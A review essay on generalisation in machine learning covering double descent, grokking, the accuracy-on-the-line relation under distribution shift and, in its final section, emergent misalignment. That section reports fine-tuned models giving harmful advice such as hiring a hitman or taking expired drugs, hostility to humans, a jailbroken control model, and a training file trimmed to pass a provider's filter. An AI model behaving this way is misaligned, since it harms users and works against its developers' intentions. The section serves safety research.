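Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the only training example has a true value of 0, but a measurement error has labelled it 1. A model with one parameter makes its prediction by multiplying that parameter by a feature of the example. If the feature is 0.1, the parameter has to be 10 to fit the label. On a new example whose feature is 1, the model then predicts 10 when the right answer is 0.

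If we now add 99 more features, each equal to 1 or −1 and each with its own parameter, infinitely many parameter settings fit the label. The setting with the smallest sum of squares gives almost every parameter a size of about 0.01. On a new example with random signs, the parameters' contributions mostly cancel, so the prediction is typically only about 0.1 away from the truth.

With n training examples, test error peaks when the model has about n parameters. At n parameters, only one setting fits all the labels, including their errors, and it may need some very large values. With more parameters, many settings fit, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest values overall. Lavie and colleagues illustrate this by fitting noisy samples of a smooth curve with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of increasingly wiggly curves. As these are usually defined,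 the wigglier ones need larger coefficients to contribute the same amount. The smallest solution therefore describes the main shape with the smoother polynomials and uses the wigglier ones sparingly to absorb the noise. This works only if small coefficients can describe the true pattern.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape in larger image classifiers and in transformers that translate text. They replaced the number of parameters with effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. They expected test error to peak when this complexity is close to the number of examples available. Wrong labels, altered copies of the images and extra examples all make the training data harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger models.

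The same idea applies to training time, because a network can fit more examples if it trains for longer. In some large networks, the error fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. The idea also implies that more data can make a model worse, by moving the peak in error to that model's size. Some translation models did worse when trained on 4.5 times as many examples.

The hypothesis is imprecise in places. Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to decide how little error counts as "almost none", and could not say how wide the troublesome region is. The peak was strongest when they deliberately added wrong labels, and stopping training early usually removed it. They suspected that the same mechanism causes the peak in deep networks and in linear regression, but called this an open question.

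### Two ways of adding parameters

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the experiments in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent in models other than neural networks. In each experiment, the method of adding parameters changes at the exact point where the second descent begins.

The clearest case uses decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves and predict the average label in each. Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow more leaves. When it could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging more and more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With more leaves, the error followed the usual U-shaped curve or levelled off, and with more trees it only fell. They could move the peak in error or remove it by switching from leaves to trees at a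 different point. Belkin and colleagues had been open about the switch and described their measure of size as a hybrid.

In linear regression, the switch happens automatically at n features, where n is the number of training examples. Up to that point, each new feature adds a parameter to fit. Beyond it, the solution with the smallest norm is equivalent to fitting n parameters to n combinations of the features, chosen without using the labels. Further features only improve those combinations. By controlling these two effects separately, Curth and colleagues could move the peak to other model sizes and even produce several peaks.

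They also proposed a different measure of size. All the methods they studied predict a weighted sum of the training labels, so they defined

effective parameters = n × (average over inputs of the sum of squared weights)

where n is the number of training examples. A method that averages the labels of the k nearest examples gives each a weight of 1/k. The squares add up to 1/k, and the method has n/k effective parameters. With 10,000 examples, copying the nearest label uses 10,000 effective parameters, while averaging the nearest 100 uses only 100. Past the original peak, the number of effective parameters on test inputs fell even as the raw number rose. Plotted against it, the test errors formed ordinary U-shaped curves.

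For trees, this nearly removes the regularity, because the peak was where the experimenters had changed their procedure. For linear regression, it only redescribes the regularity, since anyone who keeps adding random features and takes the smallest solution will still find a peak at n and should still avoid that size. Curth and colleagues removed the apparent conflict with the textbooks and the idea that reaching a perfect fit itself causes the second descent. But their measure is less convenient for planning, because a developer knows the raw number of parameters before training and has to calculate the effective number from the fitted model.

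Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar extended the measure to neural networks in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) by treating training as a long series of small, nearly linear steps. They trained networks of increasing width to tell cats from dogs. The number of effective parameters measured on the training images kept rising with width, but the number measured on test images fell once the networks could fit the training data. The approximation is good only when each training step is small, and it would probably take too much computation for very large networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with another measure of complexity, and shows double descent in both an image network and a linear model.

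The explanation also helps predict where a peak will occur. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand categories, might take a billion parameters, more than many networks built for it had. Language models are usually even further from a perfect fit. Chinchilla, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, could not have fit all of its text exactly. The smooth scaling laws for such models are therefore compatible with double descent. A peak is more likely if a developer trains a large model for many passes over a small amount of text.

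### Grokking and the clock

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on half of the table. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps but showed very little sign of generalising before 100,000. After almost a million steps, it was nearly perfect on the other half too. A developer who had stopped when training accuracy levelled off would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

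The delay depended on the amount of training data. When the network was trained on 25% to 30% of another table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training and test equations tended to rise together. For one complicated operation, the network never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The model turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and converts the sum back into a number.

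A clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with two school identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

The cosines of 240° and 210° are −0.5 and −0.87, and the sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is 90°, or 3 o'clock. This is right because 8 + 7 = 15, which is 3 on a clock. The network then scores each possible answer C by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 90°. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

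With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring answers are only 3.2° apart, and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network separates them further by using five circles at once. Moving up by one number turns the angle on each circle by a different multiple of 3.2°: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these multiples the key frequencies. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the next number up scores about −2.

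They tested this account by altering the network. Removing the key frequencies from its output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Replacing 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3%.

Knowing the circuit let the researchers measure its growth. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only the key frequencies kept, and excluded loss is its loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed. For the first 1,400 passes over the data, the network memorised. From then until pass 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the circuit was gradually replacing the memorised answers. Test loss dropped suddenly only after that, while weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, was removing what remained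 of the memorised answers.

A long, gradual change therefore lay behind the sudden jump in accuracy. This describes grokking better, but it did not make the jump predictable. The key frequencies come from the finished network, so nobody could have calculated these two losses during the run. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when a jump would happen.

The circuit's scope was also uncertain. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the Fourier method, which uses sines and cosines at several frequencies, as specific to modular addition. Networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of analysis. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is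 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, and when the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, much as scaling laws look simple only on suitable axes.

However, networks trained on the same task do not always learn the same circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found different circuits for modular addition when they changed the training settings.

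### An explanation that predicted something new

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why a network would replace memorised answers that already work. They proposed that the network contains two competing circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, and that both can get the training data right. They call a circuit more efficient if it needs smaller parameters to give equally confident answers. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, so if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and switches later.

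A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already gets new examples right, so its efficiency stays the same. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and below that size memorising is more efficient.

This led to a prediction that nobody had tested. If a network has grokked and continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, it should go back to memorising, even though the subset contains no new data. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They took networks with perfect test accuracy, trained them further on smaller and smaller subsets, and found that test accuracy dropped sharply to near zero around the expected size. The theory also implied that the strength of weight decay should not affect where the drop happens, because it does not change which circuit is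 more efficient. The curves for different strengths were almost identical.

Near the critical size, both circuits might instead contribute substantially to the output and leave the network with middling accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least 6 clearly semi-grokked. One finished with a test accuracy of 83%. This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory was also compatible with one circuit dominating, and because Varma and colleagues suspected that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training.

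The theory has a large gap because it depends on weight decay, and Power and colleagues used none in the run that took almost a million steps. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking tends to be slower without weight decay. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The theory also does not explain why the generalising circuit takes longer to learn, or why the delay grows so quickly as data become scarce.

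Other experiments suggest that grokking has more than one cause. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. Starting training with unusually large parameters can produce it. When Jeffares and colleagues repeated such an experiment on handwritten digits, the network took about 100,000 steps to generalise, compared with about 100 from a normal start. The parameters shrink late in training in that case, but in another experiment that Jeffares and colleagues repeated, a network grokked while its parameters were growing.

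*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that the delay in generalisation can have different causes even when learning curves look similar, and derives grokking in a simplified model trained without weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) treats the length of the delay as the main question that earlier work left unanswered. Developers may be able to avoid the delay without fully answering that question. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) eliminated it on several tasks by giving a network the embedding that a weaker model had learned, and proved that this works for one artificial task.

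### Grokking in the pretraining of large models

In the original grokking experiments, a network passes over a small training set thousands of times, and researchers compare its accuracy on that set with its accuracy on similar examples it was not trained on. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains why this comparison does not carry over to large language models, so anyone looking for grokking in pretraining has to redefine it. These models train on most of their text only about once, so there is no long period of training after they have fitted all of it. The text is also mixed and partly redundant, and developers test the models on tasks unlike the next-token prediction used in training.

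Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, base their definition on what has already appeared in the model's training text. They used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". For each pair, they found the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast and the context it depends on. The model generalised late in all five grammatical phenomena they studied. Once it had generalised, its internal signals also became better at predicting whether a sentence was grammatical.

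This is good evidence that a language model can learn particular cases of a grammatical rule well before the rule itself. It is much weaker evidence for the mechanism Varma and colleagues proposed, since a general rule might take longer simply because it is harder to learn, without any competition between circuits. The word "analogue" in the title is appropriate because the experiment shows a similar delay without showing that it has the same cause.

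### From a toy network to a large one

The explanations of double descent and grokking changed different things.

| Explanation | Description | Scope | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest solution that fits | More parameters allow a choice among solutions | Models that can fit their training data | The peak moves when the data become harder to fit |
| Two ways of adding parameters | Two ordinary curves joined together | Regression, trees and boosting | The peak moves when the switch moves |
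| Modular-addition circuit | Gradual growth behind a sudden jump | Modular addition, later multiplication | None about when the jump comes |
| Circuit efficiency | Competition between two circuits | Training with weight decay | Ungrokking, and possibly semi-grokking |

A single toy network is enough to refute a general claim. Power and colleagues' network showed that learning can continue after the training curve goes flat, and Nanda and colleagues' showed that a sudden jump in performance can happen without a sudden change inside the network. Both results are reasons to check for the same patterns in large models, but they don't show how common those patterns are there.

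Applying the explanation to large models requires evidence that its conditions hold there. Steel advises researchers who extrapolate from animals to people to compare the two where they are most likely to differ, and the same advice applies to small and large networks. Grokking needs one solution that memorises and is learned quickly, and another that generalises and is learned slowly, with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect language models to contain many families of circuits, for skills such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. If so, their theory gives no reason to expect a language model's overall loss to drop suddenly, though the model might still improve suddenly at a single skill.

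This comparison is difficult in practice. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one small network, and their two losses apply only to that network's task. Toy networks may also be special cases. Simon and colleagues expect a theory that works for realistic networks to fail for many small or handcrafted ones. If they are right, a good explanation of a handcrafted network may not be a simple version of the right explanation for a large one.

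Ungrokking suggests a more direct test. Researchers could continue training a language model on text with most examples of one grammatical rule removed, varying how many remain. If circuit efficiency explains how the model learned the rule, the model should suddenly lose it when the number of examples falls below a critical amount, and that amount should not depend on the strength of weight decay. If performance instead declines gradually, or the critical amount changes with weight decay, the explanation probably does not extend to that skill.

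## The linear relation between accuracy on familiar and on shifted data

Double descent and grokking concern new examples from the same source as the training data, but developers often use models on data from other sources. A network trained to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras may later have to identify them in photographs taken elsewhere, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. Researchers call this a distribution shift. It usually lowers accuracy, and older theory gave only loose limits on how much.

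Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that, for many kinds of shift, a model's accuracy on familiar data (held-out examples from the training source) closely predicted how far its accuracy would fall on the shifted data. Other researchers later found shifts for which the relation reverses, so that higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted data. They also found reversals within datasets that had seemed to confirm the original relation.

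### Three thousand models

Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large image networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, after converting both with the probit function. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. On these axes the models lay close to a straight line:

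probit(shifted accuracy) = a·probit(familiar accuracy) + b

Suppose that a = 0.8 and b = −0.2.

| Familiar accuracy | Its probit | Probit for shifted data | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.47 | 68% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.83 | 80% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.12 | 87% |
| 98% | 2.05 | 1.44 | 93% |

A developer who had tested only the first two models on shifted data could calculate a and b from those two results and predict the other two. The choice of axes also affects the predictions, since a straight line through the first two raw percentages would give 89% for the last model instead of 93%.

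The fits were very close for most of the shifts that Miller and colleagues listed as linear:

| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.996 | 219 |
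| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Animal photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Animal photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The last fit is loose. For CIFAR-10, though, the relation also held under deliberate changes, which is the kind of invariance Woodward asks for. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved the model along the same line.

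Miller and colleagues also listed exceptions and concluded that not all shifts follow a line. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides for detecting breast cancer, models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. For CIFAR-10 photographs with added random noise, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. Pretraining on other images sometimes put models on a different line.

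### Choosing models and doing without labels

If the line slopes upwards, the model that does best on familiar data will also do best on shifted data, so a developer can choose between models without collecting shifted data. The line is also a baseline for research on robustness. Better familiar accuracy already comes with better shifted accuracy, so Miller and colleagues proposed that a method for making models robust should raise shifted accuracy above what the line predicts. Few methods seemed to do so. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven datasets to compare ordinary training with methods designed for shifted data, and ordinary training matched the best of those methods.

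Estimating a and b normally requires shifted data with correct labels, which can be expensive. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate them for neural networks without those labels, by measuring how often two networks give the same answer. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and offset.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 80% of familiar images and 68% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 90% and 80%. These are the figures from the earlier example, so the line again has a slope of 0.8 and an offset of −0.2. We can then predict, without labels for the shifted images, that a network with 95% accuracy on familiar images should get about 87% of the shifted ones right.

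On datasets where agreement followed a line, these estimates were off by at most 2 percentage points on average. Developers can also use agreement to check whether an estimate is reliable. On Camelyon17, the R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so a developer could see from unlabelled slides that the estimate was unreliable. Nobody had a good explanation for the match between the two lines. The match failed for the other kinds of model that Baek and colleagues tried, such as random forests, even where those models' accuracies followed the same line as the networks'.

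### Lines that slope the other way

One can easily describe a shift that should reverse the relation. Suppose models have to tell cows from camels, and in 95% of the training photographs the background matches the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand. A model that uses only the background scores 95% on familiar photographs, while one that uses only the animal's shape scores 90%. In a new region where the background matches the animal only 60% of the time, the first model falls to 60% and the second stays at 90%. Researchers call a cue like the background a spurious correlation.

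Earlier surveys had reported no such reversals in real data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for them in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained each network's last layer 100 times, with ten new seeds and one to ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on familiar slides did worse on slides from the new hospital. Accuracy on familiar slides varied little, so they trained another 24,000 versions with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. These covered a wider range of accuracy and made the downward trend obvious.

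Teney and colleagues also found reversals, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets with standard training methods. This matters because the 24,000 extra versions are unusual models, and a sceptic could say that nobody would use them.

They could also reproduce the earlier surveys' failure to find any downward trends. When they kept only the ordinary versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks on one graph, the trends disappeared into a vertical band. Studies that keep only the models with the best familiar accuracy can miss such trends for the same reason. The paper introducing the Spawrious benchmark tuned every method for familiar accuracy, reached 98–99% with all of them, and reported no correlation with shifted accuracy. A correlation would have been hard to detect with so little variation in familiar accuracy.

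Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with nuisance features (details of the input unrelated to the right answer), can be enough to make the correlation negative. A model can fit a wrong label by relying on such details, which may lower its accuracy only slightly on familiar data but a lot on data where the details change. For linear classifiers, they proved a lower limit on the resulting error. A linear relation that holds for carefully labelled data may therefore fail under the same kind of shift when the labels are poor.

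### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a spurious cue, and showed that the line disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark with a clear line therefore cannot test whether a method protects against such cues, although many researchers had taken the line as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. Most of the leading benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues examined had such a line, which could also explain why ordinary training did well in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison.

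Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. The shortcut still works on test X-rays from another hospital if treated patients there also have tubes, so the model looks robust. But it would fail on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

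Miller's measurements are still valid under this argument, but they support a narrower conclusion. A linear relation for one shift shows that accuracy on familiar data is a good guide to accuracy under that shift. It is little evidence about a shift where a shortcut the model relies on stops working.

### Reversals inside an average

The line can also slope upward for a whole dataset but downward for most of the data in it. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. Model A is right about 600 of the first 750 and 100 of the other 250, or 70% overall. Model B is right about 570 of the first 750 and 200 of the other 250, or 77% overall, even though it is less accurate on the first group, which is three-quarters of the patients.

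Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in standard benchmarks. For each dataset they trained between 710 and 4,200 models, then used an algorithm to pick the shifted examples on which models with higher familiar accuracy did worse. In one test, they trained models on several collections of chest X-rays and tested them on detecting any abnormality in X-rays from another collection. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was 0.86. Across a selected group of 55,000 (77%), it was −0.60.

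The largest group with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about 47% of a set of online comments, 25% of a set of animal photographs and 6% of a set of sketches.

An algorithm that searches for a reversal might find one by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models that the search had not used. When they searched with some families of architecture and tested on others, the reversals weakened but did not disappear. Random groups of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, and groups of the hardest examples had a correlation near zero. The reversals therefore seem real. It is less certain that spurious correlations cause them, because it is hard to say what the selected images have in common. In the X-ray set, one group of lung-lining conditions was only slightly more common among the selected images, at 68% against 61%.

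In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data." That is possible, but a correlation of −0.3 is weak, so the best model on average will often be far from the worst on the new data.

### Language models

With large pretrained models, it is harder to say which data are familiar. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that handle both images and text on their selected groups, without training the models on the benchmarks. The correlations stayed positive, with the weakest at 0.62. The researchers warned against interpreting this as robustness, because the models may have seen all of the public benchmark data in training, or none of it, and in either case there is no shift between the two sets.

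*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) avoids part of this problem by changing the training data directly. The researchers fine-tuned two such models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on mixtures with a growing share of questions that contain a misleading cue. Accuracy rose on questions with types of misleading cue absent from the fine-tuning data, and fell on ordinary questions. So the two accuracies can move in opposite directions in recent models too, though results from two models cannot show how common this is.

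A model's success on one shifted test might also predict its success on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) sets out a way to test this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two shifted scores may rise together only because both rise with accuracy on familiar data. The researchers therefore subtract from each score the part that familiar accuracy predicts, and check whether the remainders are correlated. If they aren't, a developer who already knows a model's familiar accuracy learns nothing about its score on the second test from its score on the first.

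### How much another confirmation adds

A new confirmation adds little evidence if the line would have held on that benchmark whether or not it holds more widely. Six of the ten pairs of datasets that Miller and colleagues listed as linear start from CIFAR-10, and several of the new test sets were attempts to copy the original as closely as possible. If the line holds for every mild shift, testing a hundred more mild shifts would confirm it each time without helping to show whether it also holds for shifts that break a shortcut.

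The counterexamples have the opposite bias. Teney and colleagues searched for reversals, and Salaudeen and colleagues built an algorithm to find them. Their results prove that reversals happen but don't show how often, as Teney and colleagues acknowledged. The 2025 audit's recommendation to prefer benchmarks without a line makes sense for testing robustness methods, but it would make the benchmarks an even worse guide to how common the line is. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose shifts by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking every hospital that joins a network in the next year, and report all the results.

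### Theories of the line

Miller and colleagues showed how a line could arise in a simple case. Examples of two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ, in a space of d dimensions. A linear classifier projects each example onto a direction θ of length 1 and checks the sign, so

probit(familiar accuracy) = θ·μ/σ

The shift multiplies the spread by γ and moves the centre μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, with the other centre moving to the opposite point. Substituting these values gives

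probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ)·probit(familiar accuracy) + (β/γσ)·θ·Δ

Random directions are nearly perpendicular when d is large, like the arrows in the superposition account, so θ·Δ is typically only about 1/√d. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which consists of 3,072 numbers, that is about 0.02. The last term is therefore close to zero, and every classifier falls close to a line with slope α/γ.

This theory accounts for the probit scale, and a test supported its prediction that noise should weaken the linear relation if the noise varies differently from the images. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. But the theory covers only linear classifiers and two classes. It also predicts a line with no offset, whereas the offsets for accuracy ranged from −0.16 to −0.31 in the six datasets where Baek and colleagues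 found a strong line.

The derivation also shows one way the linear relation can fail. The last term is small only if the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned. If a model relies on chest tubes and the new patients have none, the shift runs along a direction that the model uses, and models that rely more on tubes will lose more accuracy. Teney and colleagues proved a related result for linear regression. Adding a spurious feature lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on shifted data, provided the feature's relation to the answer changes enough.

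Miller and colleagues also discuss a condition proposed by Mania and Sra, which requires models' errors to overlap in much the same way after the shift as before it. A developer can't use any of these accounts to predict whether the linear relation will hold under a new shift without knowing which features are spurious or how the models' errors will change. Teney and colleagues concluded that nobody can know beforehand which pattern a task will show.

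Baek's agreement check comes closest, since it works as soon as unlabelled data arrive from the new setting. However, *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data fail when the groups in the data come from a strong spurious correlation. The check also relies on averages, so it could pass on a set of X-rays like the one in which 77% of images showed a reversal. To rule this out, a hospital has to label some of its own X-rays and compare the models separately for different kinds of patient.

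## Emergent misalignment: broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a small dataset, usually to make it better at one task. In February 2025, researchers led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against people's interests or its developers' intentions. Other groups soon reproduced the effect and began to recommend precautions against it, although researchers still dispute its cause.

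### Insecure code and its controls

The fullest account is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks.

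The fine-tuned model also gave harmful advice. When a user complained of boredom, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs. When another was fed up with their husband, it suggested a hitman. A second language model rated 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. A fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%. These rates depend heavily on the questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports 5.9% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o on a larger set.

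Betley and colleagues compared the model with three controls. The first was trained on secure code, and the second was trained to comply with harmful requests, or jailbroken. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. None of the three became misaligned in a similar way. The third control's result shows that the code alone cannot explain the effect. The researchers suggested that the assistant's apparent intent matters, because hiding a flaw from a user looks malicious and supplying one for a lesson does not.

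The researchers found emergent misalignment by accident. Betley recounts in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* that OpenAI's automatic filter rejected the training file until he removed the most suspicious examples. The effect is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, so they might have missed it if a stricter filter had made him remove more. He then happened to ask the model how well aligned it was, and it gave itself a surprisingly low rating.

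Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", particularly the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. These ratings are weaker evidence than a failed forecast, but they suggest that what experts understood about fine-tuning gave them little reason to expect the effect.

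### Where the effect appears

Turner, Soligo and co-authors soon produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that these datasets gave misalignment rates of up to 40%, in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of right answers did not. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, so safety training cannot be its only cause.

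Researchers made many of these datasets by instructing a language model to write bad answers, so the fine-tuned model might be picking up traces of that instruction as well as the errors. An experiment with number sequences shows that this is possible. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then deleted the instruction. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911, and models fine-tuned on them became misaligned, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

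Wang and colleagues ran a more informative test than training on another dataset made in the same way. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. When they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, it became misaligned in several subjects without ever being trained on text from a model that had been told to misbehave.

Fine-tuning on answers written by people has given mixed results. Wang and colleagues found misalignment below 1% once they left out models that had become incoherent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used chemistry answers from a public question site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones also did, to a lesser degree. Some of the misalignment measured after training on bad answers may therefore come from fine-tuning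 itself, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on good answers to the same questions.

Other studies often failed to find the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two small models on each of Turner's three datasets, mixed with ordinary chat. Only one of the six resulting models was clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. But all four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) became misaligned when fine-tuned on any of the three datasets, whatever text about AI they had seen in pretraining.

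Differences in measurement may explain some of this disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies rely on a few dozen questions or fewer, and that the measured rate of misalignment changes with the choice of judge and the score that counts as misaligned. The study tested 8 models and 13 datasets on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong.

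Replication alone was enough reason for developers who fine-tune a model on narrow data to test it on unrelated questions as well. This takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the effect turns out to be rare. Wang and colleagues also advised developers to check that the data used near the end of training is correct. But the replications did not justify assuming any particular rate of misalignment in an untested model, or assuming that a model is safe because it passed on eight questions.

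It was also unclear which remedies would work. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment in one Qwen model kept growing as the model got better at its training task, and they doubted that stopping training early would help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that stopping early did help in most cases and preserved over 90% of task performance.

### Features and directions that control it

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each active on only a small part of the text. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and tested what happened when they strengthened or weakened each one.

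The most influential feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Several other influential features related to sarcasm or satire. The toxic persona feature made models recommend more illegal acts but did not make them state more false facts, so it does not control everything that goes wrong.

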